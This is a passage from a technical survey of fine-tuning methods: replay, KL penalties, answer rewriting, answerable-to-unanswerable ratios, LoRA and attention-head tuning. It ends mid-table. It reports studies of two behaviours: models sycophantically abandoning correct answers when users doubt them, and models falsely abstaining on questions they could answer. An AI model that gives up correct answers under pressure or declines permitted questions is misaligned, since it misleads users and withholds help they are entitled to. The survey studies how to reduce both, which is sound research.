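Riemer and colleagues tried two remedies. For replay, they added passages from OpenWebText, a public web collection, and trained the model to predict each next token, as in pretraining. They had no access to Qwen's real pretraining data and assumed that random web text would resemble it closely enough. The second remedy was a KL penalty. For a prompt x with target y, the loss became

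−log p(y | x) + β KL(p(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x)),

where p is the fine-tuned model, p₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The table shows averages over the four model sizes. The last column gives the improvement on the new tasks in BERTScore, which rates how similar in meaning a response is to a reference answer. The models' average BERTScore before training was about 81.

| Replay examples per task example | β | General score lost | Gain on the new task |
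|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replay alone removed about two-thirds of the loss and barely affected performance on the new task. Adding more replay helped little, since the loss was still 4.6 points with three replay examples per task example and 4.9 with seven. A strong penalty removed almost all the loss but also over a quarter of the gain on the new task. Combining replay with the weaker penalty kept the whole gain and left a loss of 2 to 3 points. The largest model did worse than the averages, still losing 5.3 points with one replay example per task example and 3.8 with three.

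Using r replay examples per task example multiplies the training compute by r + 1. One replay example doubles it, while seven multiply it by eight and give almost the same protection as one. The KL penalty needs an extra forward pass through the starting model. In full fine-tuning, each step has a forward and a backward pass that use similar amounts of compute, so the extra pass adds 50%. Riemer and colleagues expect much less overhead with LoRA. LoRA also keeps the starting model's frozen weights in memory, so the penalty doesn't require a second copy.

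These are not abstention tasks, and abstention fine-tuning may not cause as much damage. The new tasks require short texts in a fixed style, so part of the drop could come from changes in format or length rather than lost skill. Still, the results show that a small data set and a small adapter do not by themselves make fine-tuning safe.

### Text that the model generates

OpenWebText only approximates Qwen's training data. Replay data could also come from the starting model itself, because the text it generates reflects its training. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses a model's own output to build a substitute for its private instruction data. The paper traces the rehearsal of old examples to 1995 and the generation of artificial ones to 2017.

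An influential version for language models came from Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*. It works as follows:

1. Show a base model, one without instruction training, two examples of an earlier task, and have it write a new instruction and answer in the same style.
2. Give the new instruction to the model that is about to be fine-tuned, and replace the base model's answer with this model's own.
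3. Group the results by similarity, keep the examples nearest the centre of each group, and add them to the new training data.

The base model writes the instructions because fine-tuned models become worse at continuing a pattern from a few examples. But the base model's answers are often unreliable, and training on them led to more forgetting than training on the replacement answers.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7b, a model that had learned to follow instructions by training on 52,000 public examples. They used LoRA to train it on five narrow tasks in turn, and compared generated examples with real ones from the original set. The AlpacaEval test uses a judge model to compare responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

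| Rehearsal data | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new tasks | 21.1% | 41.0% |
| None | 8.8% | 34.1% |
| 1% of the real examples | 19.5% | 36.9% |
| 10% of the real examples | 20.1% | 36.4% |
| Generated examples | 19.7% | 37.1% |

Generated examples worked about as well as real ones. With all three kinds of rehearsal, rehearsing instructions seems to have preserved instruction following much better than broad knowledge. Generated examples prevented 10.9 points of a 12.3-point drop on AlpacaEval, but only 3.0 points of a 6.9-point drop on MMLU.

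In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues kept the real instructions and changed only the answers. Answers written by the model itself preserved performance on earlier tasks better than the original answers did. A developer who mixes in a public instruction set can therefore have the starting model write the answers before training.

A model can also generate replay data without example tasks. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, researchers prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens every text. Although the model had been instruction-tuned, it produced text like its pretraining data. The first three samples began as a paper on a clinical trial, an essay about Cinderella and a Python program.

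The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting by its average accuracy on MMLU and two other question sets. They compared two ways of using replay text, training the model to predict it token by token and applying a KL penalty to the model's predictions on it. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both the generated text and public pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3. Token-by-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay.

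The researchers suggest that predicting another model's data forces the model to learn a new distribution on top of Verilog, whereas the penalty only asks it to keep its old predictions. With text that the model generated itself, this conflict disappears. If p₀ is the starting model, p the fine-tuned one, and x a text sampled from p₀, then

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = E[log p₀(x)] − E[log p(x)].

The first term does not change during training. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary loss on the sampled text. Training on generated text therefore reduces the divergence from the starting model on average. This method is noisier than a direct penalty, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token.

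The Verilog result conflicts with that of Riemer and colleagues, who cut capability loss by two-thirds with token-by-token training on public web text. The experiments used different models, different text and very different amounts of new data, any of which could explain the conflict. The results for generated replay also conflict. Riemer and colleagues could not generate samples varied enough to make a meaningful difference. The start-marker method may have solved that problem, but this Verilog experiment is the only evidence for it above 205 million parameters.

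### Ordinary answers that discourage abstention

Mixing causes a problem specific to abstention, because ordinary instruction data nearly always supply an answer, even to some questions the model cannot answer reliably. Those examples teach the opposite of what the abstention examples teach. In Wei and colleagues' tests on opinion questions, sycophancy fell most when the ordinary data were reduced or removed, which fits this concern. Some researchers who use reinforcement learning likewise claim that solvable questions dilute the training.

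Adding ordinary instruction data can strengthen a newly trained behaviour. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, and adding such data raised its accuracy on that task by up to 4.5 points from 32.9%. General conversation does not contradict web navigation, however. For abstention, the effect probably depends on how many confident answers to unanswerable questions the ordinary data contain, since those answers contradict the behaviour being trained.

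Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the ordinary examples that matter most. They took 64,000 examples from the public Tülu 3 instruction set and estimated each one's effect on abstention with an influence function, which predicts what would happen if training gave one example slightly more weight:

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the average log-probability the model gives to abstentions on 300 unanswerable questions, L(z, θ) is the loss on example z, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value predicts that giving z more weight in training would increase abstention, and a negative value predicts a decrease.

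Examples at both extremes of the score tended to involve unanswerable questions. One request with a positive score asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined because Alice is fictional. One with a negative score asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them anyway.

Luo and colleagues removed the 1,600 examples with the most negative scores, 2.5% of the data, and retrained four models from their base versions. This did not reliably increase abstention, and neither did doubling the weight of the examples with the most positive scores. Some of these changes reduced abstention.

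Replacing the responses worked much better. The researchers kept the 1,600 instructions but paired each with one of 80 general abstentions, such as a statement that the model could not verify the question's premises. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most positive examples rewritten | Most negative examples rewritten |
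|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

In these runs, at least 97% of the training examples kept their original responses, so models can learn to abstain even when a large majority of the examples are ordinary answers. The choice of examples that teach abstention matters a great deal, since random ones gave weak results. Developers may not need to compute influence for every model, because examples selected with OLMo2-1B also generally worked better than random ones on the other three models.

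The improvement came with many false abstentions. In OLMo2-7B, after the researchers rewrote the most negative examples, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68%. For every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, correct abstentions rose from about 47 to 63, and false abstentions rose from about 14 to 30. The model gained roughly one false abstention for each additional correct one, and its overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Luo and colleagues call the penalty minor, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The other three models showed a similar tradeoff when the researchers rewrote whichever examples had the largest effect.

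The new abstentions also stayed close to the kinds of question that guided the selection. Gains were largest on questions with unknown answers and those with false premises. The selected examples often did worse than random ones on questions that lacked necessary information, like the one about the dog's prednisone dose. A developer who wants a model to abstain on these questions would probably have to include some when computing influence.

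Rewriting had little visible effect on general capabilities. Luo and colleagues tested OLMo2-1B on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. HellaSwag scores barely changed, and ARC scores changed by about a point in either direction. GSM8K fell from 38.7% to 36.2%, but it fell just as far when the researchers rewrote random examples or replaced responses with sentences that merely agreed to help, so the abstentions themselves were probably not the cause. The 2.5-point drop could also be chance, since the test has only about 1,300 problems.

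Replacing answers with general abstention sentences is imprecise, because the model may have been able to handle some of those instructions. Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite prepares ordinary data more selectively, removing only the claims a model cannot consistently recall. It also directly addresses the original problem, because training on answers made of things the model knows does not teach it to guess.

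### How much ordinary data to add

Replaying a small amount of earlier data can preserve much of a model's earlier performance when the abilities involved are narrow. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b on five tasks in sequence, with 2,000 examples each, and scored the final model on all five by how closely its responses overlapped with reference answers. Without replay, it averaged 19.0. Replaying 1% of each earlier task, or 20 examples, raised the average to 49.7, and replaying 10% raised it only to 50.3. Training on all the tasks together gave 53.1. General capabilities are much broader than five tasks, and 20 examples cannot cover them, which may be why MMLU scores recovered less in the Alpaca experiment.

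Too much auxiliary data can make the new skill harder to learn. In models with 150 million parameters, Kotha and Liang found that some replay improved performance on new mathematics, code and instruction data, but too much made it worse. The best share of replay was smallest for code, which differed most from the replayed web text. Replay also helped more when the new material had been rare in earlier training. For the 8-billion-parameter models, a wide range of shares helped, so the share may not need much tuning.

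No share of mixed-in data will fully protect a model that has no room left for new information. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a model with 6 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter. Even with a penalty on replay text, it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. The same model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without this loss. Many small models now get very long pretraining, so the limit could matter in practice. However, teaching a model when to abstain presumably takes far less room than teaching it a language.

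There is little evidence on how much ordinary or replayed data to use when training abstention. Replay was the strongest baseline in tests of SEAT, a fine-tuning method that uses a KL penalty, but those tests do not establish how much replay to use. Luo and colleagues rewrote 1.25%, 2.5% and 5% of the ordinary data and found that abstention generally increased with the amount rewritten. Wei and colleagues tested a much wider range of shares for sycophancy. Neither group reports how general capabilities changed with the share. A direct test would train one model on the same abstention examples with several amounts of ordinary data, and measure correct abstention, false abstention, mathematics and code for each amount.

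## The ratio of answerable to unanswerable examples

Besides adding ordinary instruction data, a developer can change the ratio of answerable to unanswerable examples in the abstention data, which affects how readily the model abstains after fine-tuning.

### Why the ratio shifts the point of abstention

Suppose a question has certain features x, such as an obscure name, that occur in both answerable and unanswerable examples. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a training example with these features has abstention as its target:

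P(abstain | x) / P(answer | x) = [P(x | unanswerable) / P(x | answerable)] × [N_unanswerable / N_answerable]

The ratio of the two P(x | …) terms is the strength of the evidence, or how much more common the features x are among unanswerable examples than among answerable ones. The N terms count the examples of each type, so their ratio is the overall odds of abstention in the training set. Supervised training minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. A model that fitted the data perfectly would therefore learn the product of these two ratios as its odds of abstaining given x.

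If an ambiguous question has features that are half as common among unanswerable examples as among answerable ones, the strength of the evidence is 0.5. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

| Unanswerable to answerable examples | Learned odds of abstaining | Chance of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 33% |
| 3:1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 60% |
| 1:9 | 0.5 × 1/9 = 0.056 | 5% |

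The question and the evidence are the same in every row. A model that always gives its most probable response abstains on this question only after 3:1 training (three unanswerable examples for each answerable one). In general, such a model abstains when the strength of the evidence that a question is unanswerable exceeds N_answerable / N_unanswerable. This threshold is 1 after 1:1 training, 1/3 after 3:1 and 9 after 1:9. Adding unanswerable examples lowers the threshold, so the model declines more questions, both unanswerable and answerable.

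The best ratio also depends on what users ask. If a developer trains a model on a 1:1 mixture and only a tenth of users' questions are unanswerable, the learned odds of abstaining are nine times too high.

Real training departs from this idealised model in several ways. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already tends to answer or abstain, and it may stop before the probabilities match the training data. How the code averages the loss also matters, because the first token largely determines whether the model abstains or answers. If the code averages within each example, the first token of a 10-token abstention counts 30 times as much as that of a 300-token answer, and the learned odds of abstaining rise 30-fold. The effect is much smaller for trivia answers of a few words.

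The formula also treats the evidence as fixed, although the evidence depends on which unanswerable examples the developer chose. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) describes an older model, T5-Large, that learned to abstain on questions paired with random passages. It abstained on 98.3% of unanswerable questions with random passages, but on only 0.8% of those with related passages. It had learned to recognise irrelevant passages, and more examples like these would probably not have helped. Adding examples from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD raised the abstention rate for related passages from 0.8% to 99.9%.

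The formula does not hold for some training methods. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to match a frozen copy of itself that had an extra instruction to abstain on unanswerable questions. After training on 672 unanswerable problems and no answerable ones, the model falsely abstained on only 1.2% of answerable questions, whereas the formula predicts that it would always abstain. The rate was 0.9% after training on a mixture, and repeated training on a single unanswerable problem raised it only to 3.2%. The training targets were the frozen copy's probabilities rather than a fixed "I don't know", and that copy still answered the questions it classified as answerable.

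### Training with few or no unanswerable examples

Reasoning training usually uses problems with known answers, so abstention is never the right response. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models from 2025, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Longer reasoning improved accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

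Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered the rate of correct abstention.

Models that answer unanswerable questions may still detect that something is missing. Li and Gu found that Qwen3-4B explicitly noted the problem in its reasoning for nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those. After training on the single unanswerable problem, that share fell to 4.5%. A simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after this training. The training therefore seems to have changed when the model acts on evidence that a question is unanswerable, as the ratio does in the formula.

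Shi and colleagues tested whether a small share of unanswerable problems could prevent the decline. They trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems, then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unsolvable versions. The table compares the two runs. UMWP contains unanswerable word problems written by people. The four larger benchmarks of solvable problems are GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva.

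| Model | UMWP problems declined | Average change on four larger benchmarks | Change on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | −1.5 points | −8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | −2.8 points | −7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | −1.8 points | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | −0.3 points | −10 points |

The published Llama scores on GSM8K are inconsistent, so Llama's average fall may be only 1.0 point. AMC 2023 has just 40 problems, so its results are noisy. The largest fall was in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which hardly learned to abstain. Results on the larger benchmarks are more informative and suggest a real but modest fall in scores. For example, the 5-point fall on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is about four times its standard error.

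As the share of unsolvable problems in the training data rose from zero to half, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, but stayed between 50% and 53% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The unsolvable problems replaced solvable ones, so models trained on the half-unsolvable data also had half as many problems from which to learn mathematics. Shi and colleagues did not count false abstentions separately, so the drops could reflect either false abstentions or weaker mathematical skill.

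The 1.5-billion-parameter model declined about 15% of unanswerable problems when they made up 10% of the training examples, but 90% when they made up 30%. The formula predicts a smoother change. One likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model sometimes gives, and this model may have abstained too rarely at first for training to reward abstention.

The rewards also affect when a model abstains. Shi and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 for everything else. If a question is unanswerable with probability u, and the model would solve it with probability c if it were answerable, the expected reward is u for abstaining and (1 − u)c for answering. The model should therefore abstain when the odds that the question is unanswerable, u/(1 − u), exceed c. For the ambiguous question above, a 1:1 mixture gives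 odds of 0.5, so the model should abstain if c is below 50%. If a tenth of the data is unanswerable, it should abstain only if c is below about 6%. These rewards therefore encourage models to decline hard problems first.

### Sweeps over larger shares

*Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of ratios, from 1:0 to 1:1 answerable to unanswerable training examples. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that accepts text, images and sound. Each test question gives the model four people's profiles and asks about one person, who may be identifiable only from a photograph or voice. In about half of the 750 questions, that person is missing from the profiles and the model should abstain.

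| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Trained at 1:0 | 43.0% | 0.6% |
| Trained at 1:1 | 24.3% | 63.0% |

Training without unanswerable examples almost eliminated abstention, while training at a 1:1 ratio left correct answers 9.7 points below the starting model's level. Oh and colleagues recommend a ratio between about 1:0.6 and 1:0.8.

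Which model is better depends on what share of the questions are unanswerable. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, the 1:1 model scores higher on this test, at about 43% against 23% for the 1:0 model. If only a tenth of the questions were unanswerable, the 1:1 model would score 28% and the 1:0 model 39%, assuming the same rates of correct answers and abstentions. The two models score equally when about 23% of questions are unanswerable. A benchmark in which half the questions are unanswerable can therefore favour a training ratio that would serve most users badly.

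The rewards mattered as much as the ratio. With the ratio fixed at 1:0.6, Oh and colleagues changed only the rewards and penalties for abstentions and wrong answers, and correct abstention ranged from 8.4% to 28.8%. These rates are all below the starting model's 39.6%, even though 37.5% of the training examples were unanswerable. In another run, they removed the reward for identifying the right profile, and correct abstention rose to 61.3%, almost as high as after 1:1 training.

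Supervised training shows the same trade-off. An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 trivia questions and varied the share that were answerable. As that share rose, the models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The effect was larger on TriviaQA and SciQ, which contains science questions, than on Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, or SimpleQA, which contains difficult factual questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could originally answer only 7% of SimpleQA, so it had few correct answers to lose by abstaining wrongly.

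*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) tested shares of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30%, in two-point steps, for a banking assistant based on Gemma 3 12B, and chose 22%. Above 26%, the model answered far fewer of the questions it should have answered. The final assistant declined 12.0% of 258 test questions, compared with 4.3% for its starting model.

The 22% figure is the ratio of unanswerable examples to all others in the final training set (17,795 to 80,853), so unanswerable examples make up 18% of the total. Katerenchuk and colleagues trained the model in two stages and put all the unanswerable examples in the second, where they made up 46% of the data. When they combined the data in a single stage, the model declined 46.5% of the test questions instead of 13.2%, and most of those abstentions were wrong. The quality of its answers also fell sharply, so the order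 of the data probably affected more than how readily the model abstained.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models lost a lot of accuracy when "I don't know" dominated their supervised data. It suggests limiting abstentions to 20 to 30% of the examples but does not test that range. The other results do not support a single best ratio either. A 10% share was enough for three of Shi and colleagues' models and far too little for the fourth, while 37.5% did not stop abstention from falling in Oh and colleagues' experiment.

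### How labels change the ratio

When developers label questions by testing the model, the labelling threshold also sets the ratio of answerable to unanswerable examples. Suppose they sample ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the model gets 400 questions right every time, 300 between five and nine times, 100 between one and four times, and 200 never. If a question counts as answerable only when all ten answers are correct, the ratio is 400 to 600. It is 700 to 300 if five correct answers are enough, and 800 to 200 if one is enough.

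| Threshold | Answerable examples | Unanswerable examples | Chance of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 200 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 700 | 300 | 18% |
| 1.0 | 400 | 600 | 43% |

In practice the evidence would change as well, because raising the threshold moves partly known questions into the unanswerable group.

The choice of questions also affects the ratio. Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 66% of the TriviaQA training questions and 6.8% of the SimpleQA questions. Labelling by correctness would therefore give a ratio of answerable to unanswerable examples of about 2:1 for TriviaQA and 1:14 for SimpleQA. Developers can control the ratio by labelling the questions first and then sampling from each group, as Yang and colleagues did to get their even split.

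Resampling does not correct wrong labels. In Shi and colleagues' check, about 13% of the supposedly unsolvable problems did not meet their criteria. If all of these were still solvable and a developer used the data for supervised training with a 10% share of unanswerable examples, 1.3% of the training set would be solvable problems with "I don't know" as the target, and 90% would be solvable problems with correct answers. A perfectly fitted model would abstain on about 1.4% of clearly solvable problems. With a 50% share, the same error rate would make it abstain on about 12%. A lower share reduces the effect of these errors but does not remove them, and it does not fix the opposite error, in which lucky guesses are labeled as knowledge and training teaches the model to guess.

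### Removing conflicting examples

Changing the ratio reduces one kind of error but increases another, whereas better examples might reduce both. Tuned models can be poor at choosing which questions to decline. In *DeclineCraft*, other models averaged 68.5% accuracy on all the answerable questions and 65.7% on those the smaller Trust-Align model declined, so the declined questions were only slightly harder than average.

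*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attributes much false abstention to two kinds of conflict in the training data. In a static conflict, questions with similar internal representations have different targets. For example, a model may know which city O'Hare International Airport serves but not which city Chicago Rockford International Airport serves. Training on an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other can teach it to decline both. In a dynamic conflict, the model becomes able to answer a question during fine-tuning, but the target is still "I don't know" because the developers set it beforehand.

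Their method, CRaFT, tries to remove both conflicts:

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on each question. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers. For multiple-choice questions, it is higher when the model's probability is concentrated on one option.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions it answers most correctly and most certainly. Zhu and colleagues call this step rehearsal training. It is a trial run that shows how fine-tuning changes the model's answers, and is unrelated to replay.
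3. Measure correctness again using the copy. Discard any question below the correctness threshold whose score stayed the same or rose, since its "I don't know" label may become wrong during training.
4. From the remaining questions, keep the known ones with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest. Fine-tune the original model on these.

Steps 2 and 3 address dynamic conflicts, and step 4 addresses static ones. In one trial run, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained only on questions it already answered well, but its score still improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had initially scored below 0.5.

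Zhu and colleagues compared CRaFT with ordinary labelling by correctness, and both methods used four unanswerable examples for every answerable one. They trained on MMLU and TriviaQA separately, then tested transfer on the ARC science questions and Natural Questions. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which declined nearly all the remaining questions.

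| Test | Starting model, correct / wrong | Ordinary labels, correct / wrong | CRaFT, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| ARC | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that CRaFT reduces false abstention, but it gave fewer correct answers than ordinary labelling in seven of eight comparisons across two models. On MMLU, Llama-3 declined 37% of questions after CRaFT and 14.5% after ordinary labelling. The case for CRaFT rests on their combined score, which can be written as

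score = C − C₀ × W/W₀,

where C and W are the percentages of correct and wrong answers after training, and C₀ and W₀ are those of the starting model. If the starting model declined questions at random until its wrong answers fell to W, it would have C₀ × W/W₀ correct answers left. The score is therefore the number of percentage points by which the trained model beats random abstention.

By this measure, CRaFT scored 34.0 on MMLU against 20.4 for ordinary labelling, and 21.5 on TriviaQA against 18.8. Its abstentions on MMLU were clearly selective. Compared with ordinary labelling, CRaFT reduced correct answers by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0 points, whereas declining at random would have lost about three correct answers for each wrong one avoided. But both methods scored close to zero on Natural Questions, so training on TriviaQA gave Llama-3 no advantage there over declining at random.

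Some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to abstention, and filtering the "I don't know" labels would not prevent that part of the loss. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 on TriviaQA's original answers, correct answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0% and wrong answers rose from 33.2% to 38.1%.

The classifier in An and colleagues' *Purging the Gray Zone* filters the data by the model's internal activations instead of its sampled answers. They train it by logistic regression on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If w and b are the classifier's weights and bias, and h is the vector of activations at the last token of the question, the distance from the boundary between known and unknown is

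d = |wᵀh + b| / ‖w‖.

The classifier labels the other training questions, and only the 25% farthest from its decision boundary are kept. Its predictions near the boundary were little better than chance.

To compare selections, they combined two scores, one for answering the questions the starting model got right and one for abstaining on those it got wrong. These are the combined scores for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA:

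| Training examples | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Random questions, labelled by correctness | 75.0 |
| Quarter nearest the boundary | 73.2 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 |
| Questions with ten correct or ten wrong sampled answers | 76.2 |
| Quarter farthest from the boundary | 77.6 |

The three quarters contain equal numbers of questions, so the choice of examples mattered even with the amount of data fixed. Keeping only questions with ten correct or ten wrong answers achieved nearly half the improvement and needed no classifier. Stricter filtering eventually lowered the score, which fell to 68.1 when An and colleagues kept only the farthest 6.25% of questions.

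Filtering can also change the ratio, which An and colleagues did not hold constant in these comparisons, so some of the improvement could come from a different ratio. But the scores for answering and abstaining both rose on TriviaQA for Llama-3 and Qwen3, which is harder to explain by a change in the ratio alone.

### Which abilities the ratio protects

Answerable examples protect against false abstention mainly on questions that resemble them. After Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10% unsolvable mathematics problems, it declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions in the SelfAware dataset, up from 9%. They present this as evidence that the model learned to recognise its limits. But they did not test it on answerable factual questions, so it may have been declining factual questions in general. The training set contained thousands of solvable mathematics problems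 but no answerable factual questions to discourage this.

None of these sweeps measured coding, creative writing or general instruction following. Li and Gu did check whether abstention spread to safety refusals, using 128 harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3-4B refused none of the harmless ones before or after training. This is encouraging, but their method does not use fixed "I don't know" targets, so the result may not carry over to ordinary supervised training.

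More answerable examples could harm other abilities. Adding trivia answers, for example, would reduce false abstention on trivia but also train the model to answer briefly, without writing out its working. A developer who wants to preserve the model's ability to write worked solutions or code would need training examples that contain them.

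## Training only adapters or selected attention heads

Training data mainly protect the abilities they cover. Developers can also freeze most or all of the model's original weights during fine-tuning, training only a small adapter or the components that produce the unwanted behaviour. Other behaviour can still change, because every computation passes through the trained parts.

### How LoRA works

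A language model consists largely of weight matrices, tables of numbers that turn one internal state into another. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + (α/r) AB

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The rank r is usually far smaller than d and k, and α sets the scale of the change. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B contain 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. At rank 256, it trains 12.5% as many.

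Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) explain in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that most implementations fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product AB is then zero, so training starts with the original model's behaviour unchanged. Developers also choose which matrices to adapt. The earliest applications adapted two in each attention layer, but adapting all the main matrices has since become standard.

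An adapter with few trainable parameters can still change a model substantially. Its rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not the size of the change or the number of prompts it affects. At rank 1, A is a single column a and B is a single row b, and the adapter adds α(b · x)a to the output for an internal state x. This shifts the output along a whenever x has a nonzero component along b. If the internal states for all questions share some component along b, a rank-1 adapter could push the model towards "I don't know" on all of them.

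*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of attention. The analysis suggests a fairly abrupt transition to forgetting as the adapter's change grows, and another that depends on the number of layers. This fits the experiments of Riemer and colleagues, where adapters smaller than 0.5% of the model lowered general performance by up to 21 points without replay.

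### Finding the heads behind sycophantic apologies

Pinpoint tuning trains a selected part of the original weights. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* to stop models from apologising for correct answers. They asked the model a question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to its answer, and then asked for a final answer. Llama-2-13B-Chat apologised for 99.92% of its correct answers and abandoned 81.11% of them.

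Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used path patching, which measures each head's direct effect on the response:

1. Run the model on a conversation in which the user doubts the answer, and record the output of every head.
2. Do the same for a matching conversation in which the user says "I do think that's right. Are you sure?"
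3. Return to the first conversation and replace one head's output with its output from the second. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
4. Measure how much the model's preference for an apology changes, and repeat for every head.

The model's preference for apologizing is F = y_apology / (y_apology + y_confirm), where the y terms are its scores for the first word of "Apologies" and of "Yes, I'm sure". A head's effect is the relative change in F when its output is replaced, averaged over many conversations. For example, a drop from 0.80 to 0.76 is an effect of −5%. The strongest head in Llama-2-13B had an effect of −5.1%, and only about 4% of the heads had a noteworthy effect.

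To check the ranking, Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top heads, one head after another, with each head's average output over the conversations in which the user expressed no doubt. The rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to at least 40%, so these heads do contribute to the behaviour.

The selected heads placed 0.46 of their attention on the user's challenge, compared with 0.15 for other heads, but they placed the remaining 0.54 on the rest of the conversation, so they are not dedicated to the challenge. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Gemma-3, where the heads most closely linked to sycophancy concentrated on the later part of the dialogue.

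Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned only the top 32 heads in the 7-billion-parameter models, the top 64 in Llama-2-13B and the top 192 in Llama-2-70B. The 64 heads in Llama-2-13B contain 168 million weights, 1.3% of the model's total. The training conversations came from four question sets. In some conversations, the assistant defended a correct answer, and in others it apologised for a wrong one and corrected it.

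### Results on Llama-2 and Mistral

The next table compares pinpoint tuning with full fine-tuning on the same data. The two sycophancy columns show how often the model did not apologise and how often it kept its answer, among questions it first answered correctly. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need multi-step reasoning. The last column is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after training, averaged over 1,000 web texts.

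| Model | Did not apologise | Kept answer | StrategyQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.39% | 21.18% | 37.03% | 24.72% | 16.46% | – |
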